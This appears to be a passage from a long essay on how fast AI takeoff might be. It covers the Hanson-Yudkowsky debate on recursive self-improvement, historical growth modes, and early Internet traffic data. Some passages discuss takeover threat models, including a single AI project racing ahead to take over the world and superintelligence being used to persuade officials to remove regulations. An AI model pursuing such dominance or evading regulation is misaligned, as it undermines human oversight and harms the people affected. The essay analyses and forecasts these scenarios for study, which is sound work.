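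His example of a weak loop is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. If it compiles itself, it might become 20% faster and so have time to find a few more improvements on the next pass. With k = 0.2, its total gain rises from 20% to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%.

A small group is also limited because most of the technology it uses comes from elsewhere. Engelbart's team couldn't improve the factories that made its computers or the power stations that ran them. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up that progress by 0.5%. In the model, a group that accounts for a share s of the relevant work has a feedback of s × k instead of k. If k is 1.2 for the whole world, a group with a 1% share has a feedback of 0.012. It would need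 a share of more than 83% for its own feedback to exceed one.

The computer industry could therefore be in a powerful feedback loop while every firm in it remains far below the threshold. Engineers could hardly design a modern chip without computers that contain earlier chips. Yudkowsky accepted that computer mice had spread throughout the world, but said they had done so in a broad, slow cascade that blended into ordinary economic growth. To race ahead, a single project would itself have to do most of the work that drives its progress.

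He thought an AI might do this, since it could take over the research as well as use the results. He illustrated the danger with emulated human brains running 10,000 times as fast as ours, in a world where machines can build any new hardware immediately. In a 50-minute lead, they could do almost a year of research. If they used that time to find a way to think 50% faster, they would do all their later research faster. But the change need not be sudden, because self-sufficiency comes in degrees. Yudkowsky pointed out that machines might make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, while rivals followed close behind.

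Hanson wasn't satisfied, and asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made office workers only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to minds should count as recursive, when every innovation that lets people change something new creates more opportunities for growth. Yudkowsky answered that the right measure was how much of a gain goes into making still better tools, not how much it helps office work. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. The two were making different guesses about the value of k, which neither had measured.

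EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, is a difficult case for Yudkowsky's reply. It used rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and could rewrite them, including the rules it used for rewriting rules. Yudkowsky called it, in an important sense, more recursive than humans or natural selection. EURISKO won a tournament of the war game *Traveller* without having played a human before, but then it ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat's help. A program's ability to rewrite itself doesn't guarantee a high k. Yudkowsky explained the failure by saying that EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that such programs needed a great deal of everyday knowledge, and he spent decades having people enter it by hand. Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible, and it fits his emphasis on many small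 pieces.

The model also leaves out how long each round takes, so showing that k is above one does not show that a takeoff would be fast. Suppose a first improvement of 5% starts a loop with k = 0.95 in which each round takes a day. The total gain reaches 95% in about two months. With k = 1.01 and rounds that take a year, the same gain takes about 17 years. The weaker loop would count as a fast takeoff if the first step were large enough, while the stronger one would take decades to produce a dramatic gain.

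There is also no reason to expect k to stay constant. It can fall as researchers use up the easy improvements, or rise as a system takes over more of its own development. The model also treats all improvement as one quantity, although a faster chip, a better theory and a cheaper factory can't simply replace one another. Finally, it leaves out rivals, and a group with a strong loop gains much less of a lead if everyone else can copy each improvement within a week.

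### Why some winners take everything

Hanson tried to work out when copying and other forces keep competitors close to one another. He started with firms that make lawnmowers or cell phones and listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best product gets ahead of the others. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them, so their dispute was about how AI would rate on these factors.

One factor is whether a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones, the lumpiness that Hanson saw as the key to Engelbart's failure. If quality is the sum of four equally important and independent choices, one firm may well get all four right while another gets none. With 10,000 such choices, luck mostly evens out, and the relative differences between firms are about one fiftieth as large.

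Information leaks also narrow the gap between competitors by letting the losers copy the winner, and shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Trade narrows the gap too, because a firm that buys parts from its rivals makes them richer when it succeeds.

The first form of life is Hanson's most extreme case of a single winner. Microbes today often pass genes to one another, which works because they all use nearly the same genetic code. A competitor with a different code would have lacked this shared standard, so it could not have used the genes that made our ancestors successful.

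Humans and chimpanzees share the genetic code but don't interbreed, which is Hanson's explanation for why chimpanzees gained nothing from the human leap. Humans did interbreed with Neanderthals, who were closer relatives. Most people outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA, although the Neanderthals still disappeared as a separate group.

Trade didn't help the chimpanzees either. The Skeptic in *Surprised by Brains* appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth. Humans can easily explain ideas to each other, and their innovations have spread through imitation and conversation as well as conquest.

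In the comments on the dialogue, Hanson asked what would stop innovations from spreading in the same way among AIs and people. Yudkowsky replied that the important advances would be changes to the AI's equivalent of a brain, and that a human could no more adopt a better mental algorithm than a chimpanzee could adopt a human cortex. He also expected AIs with different designs to have trouble trading improvements.

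His answer is more convincing for people than for rival AI projects. An AI is a computer file, so a project that obtains a copy gets every improvement at once. Chimpanzees had no such way to acquire human abilities. Even without a copy, rivals might learn enough from a published paper or a departing employee. How quickly improvements spread in practice depends on how well developers keep secrets, and we can't learn that by comparing species.

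### Smaller gains for those who came first

In *History of Transition Inequality*, a blog post from June 2008, Hanson estimated how much the first movers gained in later transitions. He wrote that in Europe, Africa and Bali, between 20% and 50% of the population after the arrival of farming descended from invading farmers. The rest descended from locals who had learned to farm quickly enough to survive. For industry he used Western Europe, which had about 18% of the world's people in 1500. He thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Western Europeans, so their share probably grew less than threefold.

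Hanson concluded that the advantage of going first had shrunk with each transition. Ancient DNA has since weakened this pattern by showing that the first farmers in much of Europe descended mostly from people who had moved there from what is now Turkey, so the locals did worse than he believed. Counting descendants also understates how much the pioneers of industry gained. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europeans had gained more in wealth, and one reader objected that the inequality that matters is in power. By 1914 European states ruled much of the world, though their dominance was far less complete than that of humans over chimpanzees.

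Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity*, posted the next day, offers three explanations for the shrinking advantage:

- The economy now doubles within fewer human generations, so the pioneers have less time to outbreed everyone else before others catch up.
- People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its inventors replacing anybody.
- Regions depend on each other more. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, which gained much more relative to outsiders.

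From these he predicted only moderate inequality in the next great transition, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world. He noted that the first explanation depends on how long a generation lasts. For software that can copy itself in minutes, it would predict greater inequality. A commenter objected to the second because farmers and factory owners could hardly hide their methods, while a firm can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell only the results. The third holds only while the leading project needs the rest of the world, and in Yudkowsky's scenario the project stops needing it.

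The ARPANET was at the opposite end of the scale from the first cell. Its designers needed computers of different makes to communicate, so they had to agree on shared protocols, and they let anyone read and use them. Engelbart's laboratory, the nearest thing to a real UberTool, ran the library where its potential rivals got these protocols. The Internet's later protocols were also open, so a university or firm that joined could benefit from everyone's improvements without buying them from a single owner.

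Although the Internet's protocols were open, a few companies came to dominate the services built on them. Google kept its page-ranking methods secret, and Facebook profited from another factor on Hanson's list, that people often want to use whatever product others already use. The shared protocols kept any one company from owning the network, but they also let a company with a secret or a head start reach customers all over the world.

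## How fast the early Internet grew

Engelbart's laboratory joined a network that began with four computers and grew into the Internet, which billions of people now use. Some writers on AI cite this growth as a warning, because experts dismissed the Internet when it was crude. Others cite it to show how slowly people absorb even a powerful technology. The Internet's growth is well documented, unlike that of the first cells and the first humans.

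### From four computers to a million

The first message on the ARPANET went from Los Angeles to Engelbart's institute in 1969. According to Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, the system reportedly crashed when the sender reached the "G" in "LOGIN". The number of connected computers then grew as follows:

| Year | Computers | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
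| 1969 | 4 | – |
| 1971 | 23 | 10 months |
| 1984 | 1,000 | 29 months |
| 1987 | 10,000 | 11 months |
| 1989 | 100,000 | 7 months |
| 1992 | 1,000,000 | 11 months |

The counts are round numbers, so the doubling times are approximate. Growth was slow in the 1970s, when the network mainly served organizations that worked for the US Defense Department. In 1983 the ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, a set of protocols that lets separate networks join together. Two years later the National Science Foundation (NSF) created NSFNET to link five supercomputer centers, and many universities soon connected to it.

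If the number of computers on the Internet had kept growing at its 1971 to 1984 rate, it would have reached about 10,000 in 1992. The real number was about 100 times higher, mainly because the rules about who could join had changed.

### The burst of 1995 and 1996

The number of computers doesn't measure how much people used them. Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T therefore studied traffic, the amount of data that crossed the long-distance backbones of the US Internet. They reported it in terabytes (trillions of bytes) for December of each year.

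| December | Terabytes a month | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 12 months |
| 1996 | about 1,500 | 3.7 months |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 11–13 months |

Internet traffic grew about 92-fold in the two years after December 1994. At the earlier rate of about one doubling a year, that growth would have taken about 6.5 years, so traffic ended 1996 about 4.5 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate only if it is worth at least 10 years of progress. But the trend was already so steep that traffic was about 23 times higher than expected.

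The burst also fits the pattern Christiano expects of a slow takeoff, because traffic was already doubling about once a year before it first doubled in less than four months.

Part of the jump may come from a change in measurement. The figures up to 1994 are precise but cover only NSFNET, while the later ones are estimates for all US backbones. Coffman and Odlyzko thought that little traffic bypassed NSFNET before 1995. If commercial backbones in fact carried as much as NSFNET did, traffic grew 46-fold in two years, doubling every 4.3 months, and the Internet was 3.5 years ahead of its trend instead of 4.5. The burst would disappear only if commercial backbones had carried 22 times as much as NSFNET.

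Coffman and Odlyzko identified four connected causes:

- Web browsers became easy enough for ordinary people to use. Mosaic, the first popular one with graphics, appeared in 1993.
- Customers of AOL, CompuServe and Prodigy, which ran their own online services, began to use the Internet.
- Web pages with pictures replaced plain text, so the average connected user received a few thousand bits per second instead of a few hundred.
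- Flat monthly fees replaced hourly charges, and people spent three times as long online.

The last two changes together multiply a home user's traffic by about 30. A user can make each of them only once, which is probably why the burst ended. By 1997, traffic was again doubling about once a year.

The Internet could grow this quickly because it ran over the telephone network, which was far larger. The data network that AT&T used just to control and bill long-distance calls probably carried more traffic than NSFNET ever did. But by the end of 2000, Internet traffic was around half the volume of US long-distance calls, so another hundredfold jump would have required a new network. The case for a similar burst in AI depends partly on what spare capacity it would use and how long that capacity would last.

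### New uses within a steady trend

Traffic grew without a burst at places that already had good connections. Traffic from the Internet to the University of Waterloo in Canada roughly doubled every year through 1995 and 1996, as did traffic on Michigan's academic network. The Web gradually took over most of Waterloo's traffic, but the total stayed on its earlier trend. Email and newsgroups fell from a quarter of the traffic to about 5% in six years, although their volume grew 12-fold.

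Napster, a program for sharing music files, appeared in 1999, and press reports warned that it would overwhelm the network. Within about a year, it made up around a quarter of the traffic at many universities. Yet total traffic at these universities grew only slightly faster than before, partly because some universities limited or banned the program.

Adding capacity didn't change the trend much either. When the Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States in late 1998, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth of about 88% a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko compares this regularity to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He attributes it to a mixture of technology, economics and social habits, so it isn't guaranteed to last.

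A total can therefore grow smoothly while its components change abruptly. Someone at Waterloo who extended the traffic trend in 1993 would have predicted total traffic quite well but would not have foreseen the Web.

### The myth of doubling every 100 days

For years after the burst ended, many people believed it was still going on. In April 1998 a US Commerce Department report stated that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a figure from the backbone operator UUNET. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that in 1999 data traffic doubled every 90 days. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fiber company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, too fast for the supply of fiber to keep up.

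Odlyzko showed with simple arithmetic that traffic could not have doubled every three months. If it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown nearly 17-million-fold. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that each of 150 million American users would then have been receiving about 5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Traffic actually grew 1,200- to 2,100-fold in those six years.

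The claim that the Internet was growing 16-fold a year had briefly been true, it suited companies that sold network capacity, and hardly anyone checked it. Odlyzko thought it had helped inflate the bubble in technology shares, because growth that fast seemed to justify paying any price to be first. Telecom shares crashed in 2000 when investors realized that companies had built far more capacity than their customers needed.

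The industry had made the opposite mistake ten years earlier. Around 1990, telephone companies and their suppliers expected demand for capacity to keep growing at about 10% a year, as it had for voice calls. Both forecasts assumed that a growth rate would continue after its causes no longer applied.

### What early critics got wrong

People who warn against judging AI by its present faults often cite old criticisms of the Internet. In *Newsweek* on 27 February 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers online. He had searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and received hundreds of files. On 4 December 1995, Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in *InfoWorld* that the Internet would collapse in 1996. In 1997 he blended a copy of the column with water and ate it in front of an audience.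 The economist Paul Krugman wrote in June 1998 that by about 2005 the Internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's.

Stoll had been online for two decades, and his complaints about the Internet of 1995 were mostly fair. But he wrongly treated its faults as permanent. Amazon began selling books less than five months later, and search engines improved greatly within a few years. Krugman's forecast is harder to judge, because US productivity growth rose in the late 1990s but slowed again after about 2005.

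Even people who measured the Internet carefully could misjudge how it would be used. In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko wrote that video calls didn't appeal to people and that streaming was unlikely to dominate traffic. Video calls are now routine, and streaming video makes up most Internet traffic.

These examples show that experts can mistake temporary faults for permanent ones, but not that AI's faults are temporary. People also forget correct dismissals more easily than mistaken ones. For example, telephone companies tried several times over four decades to sell videophones, and anyone who doubted that videophones would sell was right until the Internet made video calls cheap.

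### A model of slow absorption

Traffic made the early Internet look more important to the economy than it was. At the end of 2000, American cell phones carried less than a tenth as much data as the Internet backbones, but the cell phone industry earned about twice as much as Internet providers.

Hanson's *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* uses the Internet boom as a model for AI. "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, such as steam or electricity. Enthusiasts in the late 1990s believed that the Internet would quickly transform the economy. Economists replied that earlier general-purpose technologies had taken decades to have large effects, because firms had to reorganize their work around them. Hanson thinks the economists were basically right. He expects AI to take decades to noticeably affect economic growth or the share of people who work. This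 is consistent with his 2008 forecast of a rapid shift in growth, since he doesn't expect the current boom to cause that shift.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organizations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster progress in the first doesn't necessarily speed up the rest. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the first three stages with a language model, a code editor that uses it, and people who use the editor to make simple apps.

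Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for such caution is that complex models can fail in unexpected ways. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

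Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people can have access to a technology without using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently took about another year to reach 200 million.

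They also explain why AI adoption can feel faster than it is. In the 1990s, people had time to get used to the Internet as computers became cheaper, connections improved and more websites appeared. New AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made adoption only slightly faster, because people and organizations still change their habits slowly.

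### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals adopt new software slowly, but in one survey 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for institutional approval. In another survey, the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

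The two sides partly measure different things. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many doctors use AI for routine jobs such as transcribing notes. In a survey they cite, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project answers that time spent using a technology is a poor measure of its importance. It says that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a national tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

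The group mainly objects that the first phase of a takeoff wouldn't depend on ordinary users. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can apply a new one to AI research immediately. If this produced superintelligence, the companies could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to remove regulations. The group forecasts continuous but very fast progress, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is far too steep to ski down.

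Narayanan and Kapoor respond that some limits on building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The Internet's history supports their view that organizations change slowly. That history is less useful for judging the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the most important users of AI are its developers.

### Faster adoption, but still shallow use

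Generative AI has gained users faster than the Internet did. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The Internet reached about 20% two years after it fully opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

This comparison depends heavily on the starting dates. Counting from the first ARPANET message would add 26 years to the Internet's time. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that counting from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would add only about two years to AI's. But AI research is older than the ARPANET, and counting from its start could make AI look very slow.

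Another reason generative AI spread quickly is that the Internet had spread before it, so most people already had the devices and connections it needed. In the 1990s, someone who wanted to use the Internet at home usually had to buy an expensive computer first.

Growth in the number of generative AI users has since slowed. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that the share of adults under 65 using it rose 10 percentage points in a year, to 54.6%. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same series of surveys, put the share at 60.8% by August 2026.

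Other surveys give quite different totals because their questions differ. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily. Wham's *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (2026), written for a technology trade association, reported in November that 75% had used generative AI at some point and 30% used it daily.

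The figures for work give both sides some support. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to reach a similar level of use at work. In August 2026, workers used it for 5.3% of all working hours, more than the highest estimate for August 2024, and it saved them about 2.1% of their time. But only 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, about the same as the 41% that Allen (2026) gives for November 2025 in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. About 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

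AI use at work is also widespread across occupations but limited within most of them. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using generative AI, but only 40% had at least half. This looks more like the late 1990s, when many people had tried the Internet but few firms had reorganized around it, than like a takeoff already under way in the wider economy.

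### A network that invented nothing

The comparison with the Internet fails at the point that matters most to proponents of fast takeoff, because people invented everything that made the network's data worth sending. The ARPANET's designers hadn't planned for email. Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at one of their contractors, brought it to the network, and by 1973 it made up about three quarters of the traffic. Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web at a European physics laboratory, and a college student, Shawn Fanning, wrote the first version of Napster.

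The Internet had a feedback loop. Its open standards let anyone offer a new program to everyone on the network. Useful programs attracted more users, who in turn attracted more programmers. Engineers also used the network to exchange ideas about improving it. But people did the inventing at every step, and a faster network didn't make them think much faster. Traffic grew at least 20,000-fold during the 1990s, yet Coffman and Odlyzko counted only two "killer apps" in the Internet's history, email and the Web.

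Yudkowsky expected AI to do the inventing itself, which would change this loop. The Internet returned to its usual growth rate after 1996, once the effects of a few inventions and price changes had faded. AIs doing AI research might find the next improvement before the effects of the last one had faded, so growth might not slow in the same way.

Some of what slowed the Internet would also slow such an AI. It might write the next browser in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build the network to carry the traffic, and firms would have to change how they work.

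## Growth rates as a common measure, and the dispute over method

The first cells, the first humans and the early Internet each changed at a different pace, so the choice of which one to use as the model for AI largely determines the forecast. Hanson tried to avoid this problem by comparing several transitions on one measure, the time an economy takes to double in size.

He calls this an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, as opposed to an inside view, which is based on the details of the case at hand. Outside views are often more accurate for ordinary plans. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people who imagine each step of their Christmas shopping expect to finish far too early. Their predictions would be more accurate if they recalled when they finished last year.

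In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson lists four events after which growth became much faster: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Each began what he calls a growth mode, a long period of growth at a roughly constant rate.

### Two million years in three curves

Hanson (1998) set out the statistics behind this list in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised until December 2000. He started from a history of world output by the economist Bradford De Long, who had estimated the older figures from population. This is reasonable for most of the past, because people lived near subsistence and output could hardly grow faster than population. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates and extended the series back to two million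 BC.

The simplest version of his model treats the economy as several sectors that each grow at their own constant rate. Suppose an old sector of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years and a new sector of 1 unit doubles every 15. After 75 years the new sector has reached 32 units, about 3% of the total, and hardly affects overall growth. After 150 years it is nearly as large as the old one, and after 225 years it makes up 96% of the total. The economy's growth speeds up abruptly even though neither sector's growth rate changes, but someone watching the new sector would have had more than a century's warning.

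Real sectors affect each other, so Hanson preferred a formula that combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch to the faster mode sharper. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with x^a and y^a as the weights. In Hanson's best fit, a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and drew on it.

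| Growth mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speedup over the previous mode | Doublings in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million years ago | 152-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks absurd because it marks the year in which the formula's industrial term overtakes its farming term. Because a is so small, both terms contribute substantially for a long time. In 2020 each counts for half, so the economy should grow at about half the full industrial rate and double every 12.5 years. Under the formula, growth then approaches the full industrial rate, a doubling every 6.3 years, which world output has never reached.

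To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speedup would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by 246, the speedup that came with farming, gives a doubling time of 1.3 weeks for the next mode. Dividing by either of the other two speedups gives a little over two weeks.

The method is much vaguer about dates. If the industrial mode had ended after as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition comes around 2072. Hanson also checked what the formula would have predicted from data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition about 40 years too late. As a result, it predicted 22-fold growth in the 20th century, when the actual figure was 37-fold.

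### Growth in weeks, shared by many

Hanson's 2008 forecast that the economy would come to double every week to month rests on the same method. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he derived it from past speedups of between 60- and 250-fold. His arithmetic is loose, because applying those speedups to the doubling time of about 15 years he gave for the present economy yields three weeks to three months. The 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier paper fits the forecast better. Either way, the growth would be extraordinary. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

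Hanson argued that only a replacement for human labor could have such an effect. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, whereas manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy, so even vastly better factories would increase total output only modestly. Firms could build capable machines far faster than parents and schools can raise a worker. Computer prices also fall faster than the economy grows, and the cost of a machine worker would fall at the same rate. The argument does not require machines to become smarter than people or to improve themselves.

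Hanson's forecast would probably count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. If output doubles every 2.3 weeks in the next growth mode, and that mode arrives as gradually as industry did, Hanson's formula implies that world output grows by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins. Output would therefore not complete a four-year doubling first.

Hanson rejects a local takeoff and expects the next growth mode to spread through the economy, as farming and industry did. The growth series can't settle this, because world output is a total and would be the same if one firm had produced most of it. His case therefore depends on separate evidence about how much the first farmers and industrialists gained.

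### Few cases and poor records

Hanson extrapolates from three speedups, one of which compares animal brain size with economic output. He acknowledged that the two are not directly comparable.

The way Hanson divided history matters even more. A plain sum of four sectors fits the same data almost as well as his preferred formula, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it splits the industrial era into a mode that doubles every 58 years and another that doubles every 15. This adds two much smaller speedups to the list, so the next doubling time could be anything from less than three weeks to four years. In May 2000, Hanson wrote that it was hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

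The oldest population figures are close to guesswork. Hanson dismissed the usual ones as forty-year-old speculations, but one of his replacements seems to contain a mistake. Roodman (2020) noticed in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the area and population density behind that figure multiply to 9.65 million people, while the published figure is half a million. Hanson's average growth rate for the hunting era still holds up fairly well, since the figures he discarded would give a similar rate, with a doubling about every 206,000 years. But we can't tell from a few guesses spread over a million years whether growth was steady, as it must have been for the era to count as a single growth mode.

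The records of the farming era are not much better. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed them to test a rival to Hanson's account. The economist Michael Kremer had proposed in 1993 that the growth rate rose continuously, in proportion to the size of the economy, rather than in separate modes. He reasoned that a larger population has more ideas, which in turn support a larger population. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted Kremer's data up to 1700 anyway, he couldn't rule out a constant growth rate.

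Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise was part of a much older trend, so it could have been a one-off change. He thought Hanson's three modes were the neatest alternative to Kremer's curve, but found it more likely that growth before industry was too messy for any simple curve to describe.

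Christiano replied in the comments. He accepted that the early data are too noisy to use, and showed how much the conclusion depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If the world's population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is plausible without any speedup.

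Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, because the data since 1500 are better and show growth speeding up over centuries. He also argued that a model with three separate modes has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so much that one equation for all of them would be surprising. They were closer on the practical question of whether growth will explode soon. Christiano said that history left him at "maybe, maybe not", which he considered an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

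### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman worked out the continuous alternative much more carefully. Without its allowances for depreciation and random shocks, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth stays constant. Kremer's version has B equal to one. Any value above zero makes growth accelerate until output becomes infinite on a finite date.

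Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, because 2^0.55 is 1.46, and each doubling takes 68% as long as the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If this pattern held, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it 9, and the one after that 6. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, ending in 2060. Roodman's full model puts the median date at 2047, partly because it predicts faster growth than the world has recently had.

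Output can't become infinite, and people have made similar forecasts before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Open Philanthropy, where Roodman worked, notes that population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

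Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources, and output heads toward infinity, then crashes to zero.

The poor quality of the ancient data matters less here than one might expect. Roodman multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7, then divided them by 2.7 instead, with smaller changes to later ones, and the median date moved only to 2043 and 2050. The model's poor fit to the best data is a more serious problem. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model's predictions from earlier figures, and growth since 1960 has repeatedly been lower than predicted.

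Hanson's formula has the same problem. It implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output doubled. De Long's figures include an allowance for better products that ordinary statistics mostly omit, but adding it would raise actual growth only to about 2.3-fold.

Other economists doubt that growth compounds at all. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity, the part of output that extra labor and capital don't explain, rises by roughly fixed amounts, not fixed percentages. Something that starts at 100 and gains 2 a year reaches 200 after 50 years, while 2% annual growth would take it to 269. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached the same conclusion with evidence from many countries, and found that professional forecasts fit the additive pattern too. Total output can still accelerate when productivity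 doesn't, so this doesn't refute Hanson or Roodman. But Philippon represents long-run history as a series of straight lines that steepen around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Economists can therefore describe much the same past as three modes, one accelerating curve or a few straight lines, and these descriptions lead to very different forecasts.

### When the causes of a trend change

Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson would apply even if the records were perfect. In a November 2008 post, he accepted exact calculation for problems people fully understand, such as a rocket's path to the Moon, and the outside view for projects whose causes resemble those of earlier ones. But he argued that both methods fail when something new changes the causes themselves. That leaves what he calls the weak inside view, which means picturing the new causes at work and drawing only rough conclusions, where the arguments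 strongly favor one side.

Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's law. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph on which computers kept improving at the usual rate even after $1,000 bought a billion times the computing power of a human brain. That rate came from human engineers, who always think at the same speed. If the engineers were programs running on the latest chips, they would think faster each time chip speed doubled. After a first doubling that took 18 months, they would need only 9 months for the next, then 4.5, and the whole infinite series would end after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe this figure, only that much faster engineers would make faster progress.

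Economists have a well-known version of this argument. For years, inflation and unemployment in the United States had tended to move in opposite directions. When the Federal Reserve allowed more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation and the pattern broke down. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasters should therefore model what drives people's choices, because a pattern in economy-wide data may not survive a change of policy.

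Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a historical case where a trend and this kind of causal reasoning clearly disagreed. The early Internet offers a small example in favor of each. The telephone companies' trend failed when computers replaced conversations as the source of demand, but Waterloo's total traffic kept to its trend even as the Web came to dominate it.

Yudkowsky argued that people with much the same brains developed both farming and industry, so the growth rates of those eras in Hanson's series are a poor guide to a world with better minds. He therefore thought that a doubling time of weeks was probably too slow. Hanson pictured an economy of copied human minds, which mainly adds workers. Yudkowsky expected larger gains from faster and bigger minds, and the largest from better-designed ones, since no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher.

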